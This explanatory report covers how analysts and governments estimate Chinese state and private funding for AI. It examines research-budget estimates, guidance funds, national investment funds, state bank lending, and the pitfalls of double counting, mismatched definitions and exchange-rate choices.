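# Tracking who funds and develops AI in rival states, and how the findings shape investment and export policy

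## What governments try to learn about a rival's AI effort

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) try to measure one another's efforts. They read budgets and company accounts, follow investment deals, count chips and data centres, test the AI models their rivals release, and use secret intelligence. The findings help them set policy. US officials, for instance, draw on such evidence when deciding which Chinese companies American investors may not fund, which foreign buyers need a licence for advanced chips, and how much public money to spend on AI at home.

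Policymakers usually want to know how much a rival spends on AI, who pays, what the money is for, and what it produces. In *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, found the first three hard to establish for China. Chinese authorities had announced large sums for AI, but outsiders could not tell how much of the money anyone had actually spent, where it came from, who received it or what they used it for. Analysts and journalists compared the announcements with American budgets anyway, and the comparisons alarmed some people in Washington.

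Governments can easily underrate the importance of a rival's goals for AI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to be useful in the economy and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence, the human-level system that several American laboratories pursue. They support everything from chips to applications. A city that pays for robots in factories is therefore following national policy, but a count of spending on frontier models would not include that money.

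Results can be better or worse than spending suggests. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered within two years, and that many new data centres stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. She nevertheless judges the system remarkably effective at turning a technology into an industry, whatever it does to investors' returns. If she is right, even an accurate spending figure would be a poor guide to capability.

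### Why the figures differ

Estimates of how much the United States outspends China on AI vary with what is counted. A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, compared 2026 spending in two ways in one report, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). China spends about one-eighth as much as the United States by the capital expenditure of major technology firms, and about one-quarter as much ($220 billion against $840 billion) by total AI-related spending, which includes the cost of training and running models. Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail U.S. Peers* (2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's, using its own list of companies, put the American lead in capital expenditure at roughly six to one. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in the United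 States at 23 times the Chinese level in 2025, according to Financial Express' *The battle for AI hegemony*.

These answers need not conflict. Capital expenditure is company spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Private AI investment, as commercial databases count it, is money that investors put into AI companies through venture capital and similar deals. When a technology giant builds a data centre out of its own profits, the spending counts as capital expenditure but not as private AI investment. Neither figure measures government support as such, and the ranking there may be reversed. Recorded Future, a commercial intelligence company, judged in 2025 that government-led funding in China was probably larger than federal and state funding in the United States.

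Promised money causes more trouble than any of these categories. *Announced* money is what a fund or programme says it will raise, *committed* money is what investors have pledged, and *paid-in* money is what they have handed over. The gap between announced and committed money is large for China's guidance funds, which are government-sponsored investment funds that mix public and other money to buy stakes in favoured industries. In the count Wang uses, which runs to the end of 2024 and excludes infrastructure partnerships, 2,023 such funds had a combined target of 10.39 trillion yuan and commitments of 6.44 trillion. Her source does not count paid-in money.

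News reports sometimes inflate funding figures. In 2025 the Chinese government launched a national venture capital fund of 100 billion yuan, which it hopes will draw in a trillion yuan of regional and private money over its lifetime. Digital Today, reporting on a Beijing news conference, gave the fund's total size as about 1 trillion yuan, overstating it tenfold by treating the money the government hoped to attract as the fund itself.

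Colvin and colleagues call a government expenditure *actual* only if the government has spent the money or formally set it aside. They call it *planned* if yearly budgets exist but the government has not yet set the money aside, and *aspirational* if there is a desired total but no annual budget.

Comparisons of AI funding can also mislead when the figures cover different periods. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek article that relays the New York Times. That averages less than $8 billion a year over 24 years. The same article gives $285 billion for American private investment in AI in 2025 alone, so comparing the two totals directly makes them seem far closer than they are.

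Multi-year plans invite a similar mistake, and they also tend to be reported twice. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that China was preparing to put 2 trillion yuan into data centres over five years. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the figure to January 2025, when officials projected that building data infrastructure would bring about that much total investment. An analyst who logged the projection and the Bloomberg report as separate programmes would have counted the money twice. Spread evenly, the total comes to 400 billion yuan a year from all investors together.

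Governments also try to learn what a rival's money buys. Public AI research spending, defined narrowly enough to compare across countries, is government money for AI research and development, excluding purchases of finished systems and equity stakes. American budget rules define research as creative and systematic work that adds to the stock of knowledge or devises new applications of it, and they count buildings only where a research programme needs them. A data centre that rents out computing time to businesses does not qualify. Equity stakes are excluded because the investing fund gets shares in return, which it may later sell at a profit. The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* mentions China's 60 billion yuan AI investment fund and some $7.2 billion in US federal AI contracts, with the caution that the figures are not directly comparable.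 They differ because the fund buys shares, while the contracts pay for goods and services.

An invented example shows how such gaps multiply. A programme announces 10 billion yuan and raises 4 billion. In its first year it pays out 1 billion, mostly for a data centre and shares in a robot maker, with 0.3 billion going to AI research. All four figures are true, but the largest is 33 times the smallest. If a rival government spends the equivalent of 0.5 billion yuan a year on AI research, its budget is one-twentieth of the announced sum but two-thirds larger than the amount that reached researchers.

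In 2018 the city of Tianjin announced an AI fund of 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion. A 2019 Politico article compared the fund favourably with US federal spending on AI research. Colvin and colleagues proposed four tests for such a comparison: the money must be an actual outlay, be for research and development, be for AI, and come from the central government. The figure must also be yearly. The Tianjin fund appeared to be neither an outlay nor central government money, and it was not focused on research or stated per year. The researchers also checked whether the figure was plausible against the roughly $260 billion that China's companies and governments together spent on research of every kind in 2017. If the fund were a single year's AI research, one city's spending on AI alone would equal 6 per cent of that total.

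The four tests are strict because they are meant to find Chinese figures comparable to American federal ones. They do not measure importance, so a fund that fails all four may still pay for many chips.

The fourth test, central money only, also raises the question of who counts as the state. Provinces and cities run AI programmes of their own, often with no visible central involvement, and these have no close counterpart in US federal accounts. State-owned companies are even harder to classify. Colvin and colleagues count them as business because nobody can say what fraction of their spending is really the government's. This choice affects large sums. *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*, in China Banking News, reports that researchers at Renmin University expected 490 billion yuan of AI investment in 2025 from China's technology giants and its three big telecoms operators.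 Bank of America's forecast for the same year, reported in Tech Wire Asia, had 172 billion from the internet companies and put the telecoms operators in a separate remainder. Part of the difference comes from including the operators, which are state-owned.

Analysts must also choose how to convert yuan into dollars. At market exchange rates the effect is usually small; Reuters valued the Tianjin fund at $16 billion rather than $15 billion. Purchasing power parity, a conversion that adjusts for what money buys in each country, can change the figure much more. Suppose a bank gives one dollar for 7 yuan, but 4 yuan buy in China what a dollar buys in America. A payroll of 28 billion yuan is then worth $4 billion at the market rate and $7 billion at purchasing power parity. The $7 billion figure better indicates how many engineers the money hires. The market rate is right for imported chips priced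 in dollars, so no single rate suits a programme that pays for both.

Last, analysts have to decide what counts as AI. Colvin and colleagues found the one official US definition they knew of too abstract to apply consistently, so they accepted any programme labelled AI and warned that such programmes often fund robotics, integrated circuits or cloud computing as well. Some figures labelled AI measure the size of the industry rather than investment in it. For example, a Chinese research institute expected the country's "core AI industry" to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan (about $170 billion) in 2025, according to China Daily's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). That is well above the $100 billion industry that RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) gives as the Chinese government's aim for 2030. The industry may have grown faster than planned, or "core" may now cover more than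 it did.

### Where Chinese AI money comes from

Government budgets fund most basic research, through bodies such as the National Natural Science Foundation, and subsidise favoured firms. State funds buy shares in companies, often young ones. State-dominated banks provide loans, and lending to small and medium-sized technology firms stood at 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, though this covers all technology, not just AI. The large technology companies spend their own profits and, increasingly, borrowed money on data centres. Private and foreign investors, who financed much of the earlier internet boom, have pulled back. By Wang's figures, the share of Chinese venture deal value with foreign participation fell from 54.8 per cent in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023, and in 2024 state capital made up 82 per cent of new contributions to funds. Companies also raise money on stock exchanges.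 Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes how Shanghai's STAR Market speeds up listings in sectors that the state favours.

Local governments provide some help as free or subsidised compute instead of cash. Compute means the computing work used to train or run an AI model, or the hardware that supplies it. If a company trains a model on free hardware, the cost of that hardware doesn't appear in its accounts.

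These channels overlap, so adding them up can count the same money more than once. Luong notes that the "private" investors in guidance funds are often state-owned companies and state-run banks. A state bank might put money into a fund, the fund might buy shares in a start-up, and the start-up might spend the proceeds on servers. The same yuan could then appear as bank finance, fund capital, a venture deal and capital expenditure. Analysts who want a total have to count the money at only one of these stages.

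### Who does the watching

US government agencies divide this work according to their legal responsibilities. The Treasury runs outbound investment screening, which requires American investors to report or forgo certain investments abroad, so it needs to know who owns and funds Chinese AI companies. The Commerce Department controls exports and needs to know who is buying chips, and for whom. Its standards institute, NIST, also tests Chinese models. The intelligence agencies collect non-public information and occasionally publish findings. In September 2026, the National Security Agency issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, and the House committees mentioned below drew on it.

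Congress collects its own information on China's AI effort. In 2000 it created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission to report every year on the security implications of trade with China. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) contains a chapter on Chinese efforts to control the whole chain from chips to models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating the use of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and requested documents from American users including Airbnb and DoorDash.

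Much of the counting happens outside government. University centres such as Georgetown's CSET study Chinese-language documents and fund records. Commercial firms, including PitchBook in the United States and Zero2IPO and ITjuzi in China, sell tallies of investment deals. PitchBook also publishes notes such as *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026). BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank, follows Chinese investment in AI and examines Alibaba's accounts for evidence of it. Luong recommended that the United States and its allies jointly track venture capital going into Chinese AI companies.

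Nearly all of this literature is about China, partly because the US Congress asks about China. Lin (2026) observes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 comes up in almost every congressional briefing on the subject, and Congress pays for a yearly report on China by statute. The American effort is also easier to track. The largest American spenders are listed companies that publish their capital expenditure, and federal agencies publish what they spend on AI research. Chinese analysts can therefore measure the American effort largely from US disclosures, as the China Finance 40 Forum team did. Little has been published about other states, mainly because few people have been paid to study them.

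## Government budgets and research grants

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, told an Air Force Association meeting that spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. That implies growth of about 80 per cent a year. She called the figures estimates, and the Air Force has not published the method behind them. She did not say that the money was for research or came from the government, but commentators soon assumed both of the $70 billion. A 2019 article in The Hill, for example, compared it with the roughly $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in the following fiscal year.

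Acharya and Arnold (2019), at Georgetown's CSET, pointed out this confusion in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*. They then tried to estimate how much the Chinese government spends on AI research, which is the figure the commentators thought they were quoting. Their answer is less useful now because the data are from 2018, but the estimate is still useful to study because they set out every assumption.

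### From a science budget to an AI estimate

China's Ministry of Finance publishes no separate figure for AI, so Acharya and Arnold started from the science and technology section of its 2018 expenditure report, which totals 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion) across central and local government. Much of this isn't research. It includes administration, popular science and a large sum that the ministry does not describe. They kept the lines for basic research, applied research and experimental development, which total 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion). For each kind of research, they found a grant programme that publishes project descriptions, estimated what share of that programme went to AI, and assumed the same share held for the whole budget line.

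The estimate for basic research is based on grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of such work. A search of a commercial grants database for terms like "machine learning" and "computer vision" found 1,268 of the foundation's 2018 grants, worth $118 million, or 3.1 per cent of its grant money in the database. The foundation's own accounts show a similar share, with 1.2 per cent of funding in its main programme going to AI, or 3.2 per cent with automation included. Several of the largest grants found by the keyword search had little to do with AI. But because both methods put the share at a few per cent at most, this is the firmest part of the estimate.

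Spending on applied work was harder to estimate. Acharya and Arnold used the National Key R&D Programs, which pay universities, institutes and companies to solve specified practical problems. They read 40 funding calls issued between October 2018 and August 2019, which offered 13.6 billion yuan in total. Of the 594 sub-projects in the calls, only 22 mentioned AI, intelligent systems or a recognisable AI method. Including "smart" technology, robotics and autonomy raised the count to 85. The calls did not give a budget for each sub-project, so Acharya and Arnold divided each programme's money equally among its sub-projects. This gave AI a share of between 3 and 13 per cent of the money. They lowered the upper figure to 10 per cent because much of the additional money was for robots and smart infrastructure and would probably be spent on hardware.

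Estimating defence spending on AI required more guesswork. The ministry's report did not describe 308.8 billion yuan of science and technology spending. Yutao Sun and Cong Cao had earlier argued that such spending was largely military and that about 60 per cent of it paid for research. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, an extreme case they thought highly unlikely, and got a defence research budget of about 185 billion yuan. They had no evidence on how much of that went to AI, so they assumed the shares were roughly the same as in civilian research.

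| Part of the 2018 budget | Total (billion yuan) | Assumed AI share | AI research (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Defence research, at most | 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| All | | | 13.5–57.5 ($2.0–8.4 billion) |

Most of the total comes from the second row, where the researchers took AI's share of 13.6 billion yuan of proposed projects and applied it to a budget 27 times as large. If AI's share of the Key Programs is unusually high or low, the whole estimate will be too high or too low. The lower figure in the defence row isn't a true minimum, because it is 1 per cent of the *largest* plausible military research budget.

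Acharya and Arnold asked readers to take only orders of magnitude from their numbers. They held the conclusion that China spent "a few billion dollars" with low to moderate confidence, but were more confident that it did not spend tens of billions. Both conclusions come from the same data, but the second depends much less on estimates of AI's share of research spending. If the government had spent $20 billion on AI research in 2018, that would have been nearly a third of all the public research spending it reported, and more than a fifth even with the largest possible defence budget added. China was also funding work on many other technologies, so a share that size would mean either that AI received vastly more than the others or that the government was hiding much of its research spending. The researchers thought concealment unlikely, because Chinese officials were under pressure to raise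 research spending and so had more reason to overstate it.

If this reasoning is right, Jamieson's $70 billion cannot have been mostly government research, since it exceeds the whole reported public research budget two years earlier. It might still have been a fair estimate of something else, such as total spending on AI systems by Chinese companies and agencies. The Georgetown estimate suggests that the two governments' AI research budgets were similar in size, since American agencies planned nearly $1 billion of non-defence AI research for fiscal 2020, on top of the Pentagon's $4 billion. The estimate excludes the equity stakes that state funds take in companies, so it does not show that Chinese state support for AI was small.

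### How far grant records go

Colvin and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses were more cautious. In their 2019 framework, the source of the four tests described earlier, they hypothesised that published Chinese information was too vague for any credible comparison with US federal spending on non-defence AI research. They tested this in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) by examining the Natural Science Foundation, the Key Programs, the guidance funds and the Megaprojects (large national efforts to overcome technological bottlenecks). They chose these because applicants compete publicly for the money, which should leave records.

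Only the foundation passed all four tests. It is a central government body, and its website lists each award with the amount and a subject code. The researchers downloaded the awards from seven of its programmes and counted those coded for AI subjects such as machine learning and language processing. These awards came to 210 million yuan ($32 million) in 2018, about 1 per cent of the total.

The Key Programs also publish enough detail to analyse individual projects, and the team matched descriptions to awards for 1,216 projects worth 22 billion yuan. But the documents often don't show whether a central ministry or a local government is paying. Winners may have to add their own money, and nobody reports how much. Companies won about a fifth of the projects, and a company that uses a grant to improve a product it already sells may not be doing research as American statistics define it.

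Records for the other two were poorer. The researchers found project guides for only four Megaprojects. One was devoted to AI and had a budget of 870 million yuan, but the government had not published how much each project received. The researchers divided the budget equally among its 16 research tasks, judged that ten were mainly about AI, and estimated the AI funding at $82 million. They found no usable dataset for the guidance funds.

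AI funding through the foundation, the Key Programs and the AI Megaproject totaled $138 million. This is a lower bound for the spending that an analyst could reasonably compare with the American figures. Quoting it as an estimate of China's total AI spending would understate the Chinese effort.

The two teams agreed fairly well about the foundation but not about the Key Programs, where Colvin and colleagues put the AI share at 0.7 per cent and Acharya and Arnold put it at 3 per cent or more. Much of this disagreement comes from how they defined AI. Colvin's team also began with a keyword search, which found 61 projects, but after reading the descriptions judged only 11 to be mainly about AI. They placed another 33, worth 610 million yuan, in neighbouring fields such as robotics and large-scale data analysis. Including those 33 raises the share to about 3.5 per cent, which is within Acharya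 and Arnold's range.

The choice greatly affects estimates extrapolated from it. Using 0.7 per cent instead of 3 per cent in the Georgetown calculation reduces the lower estimate for civilian AI research from $1.7 billion to less than $0.5 billion.

Colvin and colleagues thought nobody should extrapolate in this way and concluded that a credible national estimate was impossible. Only the foundation and the Key Programs had records good enough to analyse in full, and they accounted for about 10 per cent of the roughly $60 billion that Chinese central and local governments spent on non-defence research in 2018. The rest includes regular funding for universities and for the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Colvin's team doubted that outsiders could ever examine it as closely. Both teams had also picked programmes they already knew funded AI, so the shares they found might not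 be typical.

Nobody can check the assumption that produces the range of $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. This is a strong objection to the range, but a much weaker one to the claim that China was not spending tens of billions, which needs only the overall research budget and the premise that AI did not take up a huge part of it. The premise seems reasonable if programmes known to fund AI devoted at most about a tenth of their money to it, although money outside those programmes could in principle have been spent quite differently.

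### The same difficulty in American budgets

Chinese secrecy is only part of the problem, because US figures also depend on how projects are classified. The US government's coordinating programme for computing research, NITRD, assigns each federal project to whichever of 11 categories fits best. A robot that uses machine vision counts as robotics, and AI that defends a network counts as cybersecurity. For fiscal 2020 the programme reported $654.4 million for projects in the AI category and $319.1 million for AI work in the others. The American non-defence total is therefore $654 million if an analyst counts only the AI category and $974 million, almost 50% higher, if the analyst includes AI work in the others.

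Colvin and colleagues found $138 million in China using the narrow American definition, so that figure is comparable only with the $654 million. Even that comparison covers just a few Chinese programmes.

Defence budgets are worse in this respect. Acharya and Arnold note that when an agency develops a surveillance system that uses AI, its budget documents usually combine spending on the research with spending on cameras or aircraft, communications equipment and staff pay. They seldom list the AI research separately.

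Grants in the two countries also pay for different things. China's Natural Science Foundation does not let senior researchers draw a salary from its awards, while the US National Science Foundation allows them up to two months' pay. An American grant may include a labour cost that another source covers in China. For this reason, Colvin and colleagues were willing to compare the Chinese foundation's AI spending with the US federal total, but not with the US foundation's.

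### What newer figures add

These estimates cover a period before the release of ChatGPT, and the AI share was already changing. By Acharya and Arnold's count, the foundation's AI grants roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018, and the AI Megaproject issued its first call only in October 2018. "A few billion dollars" therefore describes past spending, and updating it would require repeating the work on individual programmes with recent awards.

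Recent figures for research as a whole are easier to find. Luong testified in 2024 that China's research and development spending, including spending by companies, had passed 3 trillion yuan ($421 billion) in 2022.

In March 2026 the Nature Index, which tracks publications in leading science journals, published a comparison of government research budgets, based on work at the University of California, San Diego. According to Caixin's *China Poised to Overtake U.S. as Top Public Science Funder* (2026), Chinese government spending on research grew by about 90 per cent between 2013 and 2023, to $133 billion, while American spending grew by about 12 per cent, to $155 billion, both at purchasing power parity. Robert Conn, who co-directs the San Diego programme, thought China could move ahead in 2028 or 2029.

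These totals cover medicine, physics, agriculture and all other fields, and do not show how much went to AI. Georgetown's estimates of civilian AI spending for 2018 equal 3 to 9 per cent of the research spending reported by the finance ministry. If those shares still held in 2023, China's public AI research spending would have been roughly $4 billion to $12 billion at purchasing power parity. If AI's share had since risen to a sixth, the figure would be $22 billion, and the total would still be $133 billion. The growth rates have the same limitation, because AI's share of a research budget can rise or fall as the budget grows.

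The comparison between Chinese and American spending depends heavily on the exchange rate used. Times Higher Education, using OECD data, reports that China's combined public and private research spending in 2023 was 96 per cent of the American level at purchasing power parity but only 49 per cent at market exchange rates. If government research spending converts in the same way, the $133 billion becomes about $68 billion at market rates, less than half the American figure.

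Claims that China has overtaken the United States in research funding also depend on whose spending is counted. AAU, the association of leading American research universities, writes that China's research investment has already exceeded the American total, but its figure includes company spending, while Conn's forecast covers only government spending.

### A figure without a source

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) state in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* that the Chinese government "has invested over $140 billion in AI development", but they give no citation or dates for the figure. None of the 49 works in their reference list is about Chinese government budgets.

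The figure cannot be a year's research spending, since it is larger than the 2023 total for all fields of science combined, even at purchasing power parity. It could be right as a sum over many years that includes equity stakes, since the estimate quoted earlier for state-guided funds alone is even larger. But a reader cannot tell whether the three meant such a sum.

The number may have begun as a round sum in yuan, since a trillion yuan is worth about $140 billion. ForkLog's *China Allocates $137.5 Billion for AI Race*, for example, reports that the Bank of China will provide a trillion yuan over five years to support AI companies. The headline attributes the money to China, but the article describes a bank's plan to finance businesses, which is neither a research budget nor money already spent. Any link between the $140 billion figure and this or a similar announcement is conjecture.

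Larger figures can be misread in the same way. Jiang's *China's AI industry could see US$1.4 trillion in investment in 6 years* reports a forecast by Chen Liang, the chairman of a state-backed investment bank, that the industry could invest more than 10 trillion yuan in AI over that period. Chen's forecast covers the whole industry, much as Jamieson's figure covered all spending on AI systems in China. Analysts should leave the $140 billion out of any comparison until someone can identify its source.

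## State investment funds and state banks

Besides paying for research, the Chinese state buys shares in AI companies, lends to them through banks it controls, and gives some of them cheap computing. The share purchases are easier to trace than the loans and cheap computing, which don't appear in records of investment deals. Many of the purchases go through the hundreds of guidance funds that ministries, provinces and cities have set up.

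### How a guidance fund works

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) describes how these funds usually work, drawing on hundreds of Chinese policy documents, audits and press reports. A ministry, province or city creates the fund, sets a target size and pays part of it from its own budget. It then seeks the rest, usually 70 to 80 per cent, from outside investors, who become limited partners and share the gains or losses. A general partner chooses the investments and runs the fund. The general partner may be an agency's own management company, a state investment company or a professional firm. Officials often stay involved, and the Chinese research firm Zero2IPO reported in 2019 that government departments had final approval over investments in 29 per cent of guidance funds.

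Much of the outside money comes from the state, although Chinese documents call it "social capital", which many commentators take to mean private money. One example is the Big Fund, a national fund launched in 2014 for the chip industry. In its first phase the finance ministry held 26 per cent, an arm of the China Development Bank 23 per cent and the state tobacco company 14 per cent. A Chinese commentator whom Luong and colleagues quote found no private investors in it. Sponsors who want private partners may offer to bear those partners' losses.

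The fund can buy shares in companies directly or invest through other funds that choose the companies. Local sponsors usually want some of the money invested in their area. In 2017 a consultant reviewed more than 60 local funds and found that many required managers to invest half the money locally, down from about 70 per cent a few years earlier. Wang describes a similar condition on companies, which must bring capital back to the local economy in some form. The officials who set these terms change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave, so companies often put visible short-term projects ahead of longer-term work.

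A fund gets its money back by selling its shares, ideally after the company lists on a stock exchange. City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash* reports that the city of Hefei began investing in the memory-chip maker CXMT in 2016, when the company had no products, and that CXMT listed in Shanghai in 2026 in an $8.6 billion offering. But listings have become harder to get, and investors increasingly rely on redemption clauses, which oblige a company to buy back its shares with interest if it misses a target such as a listing date. Wang reports that more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain such a clause, and that the founder is personally liable about two-thirds of the time.

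A share purchase on these terms is much like a loan. Early repayment also complicates the statistics, because a fund that recovers and reinvests its money counts the same money twice in its running total.

### Why headline sizes mislead

Suppose a central fund of 10 billion yuan puts 4 billion into a provincial fund of 8 billion, which puts 4 billion into a city fund of 6 billion. The funds' headline sizes add up to 24 billion, but that total includes 8 billion in transfers between them. The distinct money available for companies is 16 billion, with 6 billion left in the central fund, 4 billion in the provincial fund and 6 billion in the city fund.

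To make this correction, an analyst has to know who invested in each fund, which the headline size doesn't show. The correction matters because Chinese funds pass so much money to one another. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that 73 per cent of the money government funds invested went through at least one other fund before it reached a company.

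Even a total without double counting may include money that nobody has raised. Luong and colleagues cite a Zero2IPO count from early 2020, when 1,741 guidance funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 per cent of their combined target of 11 trillion. The figures Wang uses for the end of 2024 give 62 per cent. Fundraising may have improved, or weak funds may have closed. However, the later count excludes infrastructure partnerships and the earlier one may not, so a difference in definitions could explain part of the rise.

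Some of the money that funds do raise sits idle. In 2018 China's National Audit Office found that one in six of the provincial venture capital guidance funds it sampled had never made an outside investment. Fund managers had trouble finding suitable companies, especially under local investment rules. Luong and colleagues quote a Chinese research firm's complaint that many regions had set up AI funds despite having few AI companies.

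Most of these totals come from one data supplier, Zero2IPO. Wang and the Georgetown researchers both use its figures, and *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, an academic study of the funds, relies mainly on its database. If Zero2IPO has missed funds or recorded their capital wrongly, all three accounts will contain the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate sources.

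### The national funds of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 China set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund with registered capital of 60.06 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). The industry and finance ministries established it to invest in early-stage projects, according to Cao in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*. Company records cited in The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running* list the third phase of the Big Fund and a private-equity firm under a Shanghai state asset manager as backers. Benzinga reports that the fund can invest in compute, data, algorithms and applications, and has a particular interest in embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

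The third phase of the Big Fund, the chip fund, is much larger than the AI fund. TrendForce reports that it has registered capital of 344 billion yuan and 19 shareholders, including the finance ministry and several of the largest state banks. The two funds add up to 404 billion yuan, but this counts the chip fund's contribution to the AI fund twice. Without the double counting, the total is between 344 billion and 404 billion yuan, depending on the size of that contribution.

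Few of the AI fund's holdings are public. In September 2026 it signed an agreement to invest in Kling AI, the video-generation business of the Chinese internet company Kuaishou. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) puts the investment at 1.4 billion yuan, but at least one other investor joined the deal. Even if the fund supplied the full amount, that would be little more than 2 per cent of its capital. Fundable, a deals aggregator, lists the fund as an investor in the robot maker Deep Robotics. In June 2026 the fund was also reportedly close to investing in the AI developer DeepSeek, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026).

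DeepSeek and a division of Kuaishou are odd choices for a fund meant to support early-stage projects, but guidance funds have long favoured established companies. Luong and colleagues cite figures from 2018 showing that only a quarter of guidance fund investments went to seed or start-up stage companies. Officials dislike losing state money, and some funds' rules define a start-up loosely enough to include fairly mature firms.

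The national venture capital fund of 100 billion yuan works through three layers. A national company puts money into regional funds for the Beijing area, the Yangtze delta and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong, and these invest in smaller funds that private managers usually run. Each regional fund has registered capital of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan, part of which comes from the national fund, so adding the two levels together would count some money twice. Not all the money is for AI. Nover describes a fund for advanced technology, including AI, in *China announces a state-backed AI fund*, and the fund's first deals also covered chips, quantum technology and drugs.

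Local governments also continue to set up funds. In June 2026, nine companies owned by the city of Beijing and one of its districts founded a 22 billion yuan fund, the largest local state fund of the year so far according to 投中网's *LP周报丨220亿，今年最大地方国资基金落子北京* (2026). The fund's stated purpose is to support the reform of state-owned companies. It belongs to a technology hub, but that alone doesn't show that it will invest in AI.

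### Which companies the funds choose

Beraja and colleagues, a team of economists, studied which AI companies government funds invest in and whether private investors follow. They took the names of 1,863 government funds from two commercial databases, Zero2IPO and CVSource, which record the agency that established each fund. They then looked for these funds among the shareholders listed in Tianyancha, a database of company registrations. When a fund owned part of another fund, they traced the second fund's investments through as many as four layers until they reached a company that produced goods or services. This let them link more than 90 per cent of the money to particular companies.

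To find AI companies, the economists searched registered business descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and "facial recognition", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million companies matched. Government funds invested in 9,623 of them between 2000 and 2023, for a widely quoted total of $184 billion. The definition is so broad that a maker of factory machinery might count as an AI company.

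Government funds put 23 per cent of the money they invested into AI companies, compared with 21 per cent for private funds. Government funds therefore favoured AI only slightly more than private funds did, although the difference might be larger under a narrower definition.

The $184 billion may also include money that companies never received. If it is 23 per cent of everything the funds invested, they had invested about $800 billion by mid-2023. But Zero2IPO counted $672 billion raised by guidance funds by early 2020 and $895 billion in commitments by the end of 2024. Investing $800 billion would have used up nearly all of this money, which is hard to reconcile with the idle money that auditors found. Some of the recorded investments may be pledges, or the total may include money that other partners added further down the chain.

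The economists judged a company's promise by the number of major AI software products it had made. Before the investment, companies that private funds chose had produced about three times as much software as those that government funds chose. Both groups had produced more than companies that received no venture money. Government funds were spread more evenly across the country, while some poor provinces had almost no private funds. This suggests that government funds reached companies that private investors had missed.

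By the end of 2023 the companies with government money had increased their software production by about 500 per cent, faster than the privately funded ones, which still produced more in total. A high growth rate can reflect a low starting point. A company that goes from two products to 12 has grown by 500 per cent, while one that goes from six to 30 has grown by 400 per cent but added more than twice as many products. A count of products also doesn't measure their quality.

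Of the AI companies, 4,115 had both government and private investors, and in about 71 per cent of these the government invested first. Private investors may have followed the government's lead, or officials may have picked companies that would have attracted private money anyway. More than half of the companies with government money (5,508) had no recorded investment from private funds.

Comparing direct and indirect government investment gives better evidence. Private funds were much more likely to invest in a company after a government fund had invested in it directly than after government money had reached it through another fund. The difference was larger for companies that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors value the government's choice as a signal, especially when they have little other information about a company. They acknowledge that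 a company's political connections, including corrupt ones, may also attract investors. If so, government investment would still draw in private money, but it would be a poor guide to which companies have good technology.

### Loans, computing and power

State banks lend large sums, but it is hard to calculate how much government support this lending provides. China Banking News reports that loans to small and medium-sized technology companies grew by 21.2 per cent in 2024, 14 percentage points faster than other loans, which suggests that banks were following official priorities. Because companies have to repay the loans, the subsidy is only the interest they save by borrowing below the commercial rate, plus whatever the bank loses if they default. For example, a company that borrows 1 billion yuan at 3 per cent when a commercial lender would have charged 5 per cent saves 20 million yuan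 a year. To calculate the subsidy, an outsider needs the terms of the loan and a good estimate of the commercial rate.

Cheap computing raises a similar problem. If a city gives a company free time on a data centre that would otherwise stand idle, the city may give up very little while the company avoids a large bill. Many Chinese data centres have spare capacity, so the cost to the state could be much lower than the benefit to the developer.

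The state's share of the construction spending is also unclear. The Russian trade site MForum describes the 2 trillion yuan data-centre plan as a state project, financed with government bonds and run by state telecoms companies, and says planned spending by Alibaba and Tencent is additional. Trivium China treats the same figure as the total from all investors, so the money could be mostly public or include a large private share.

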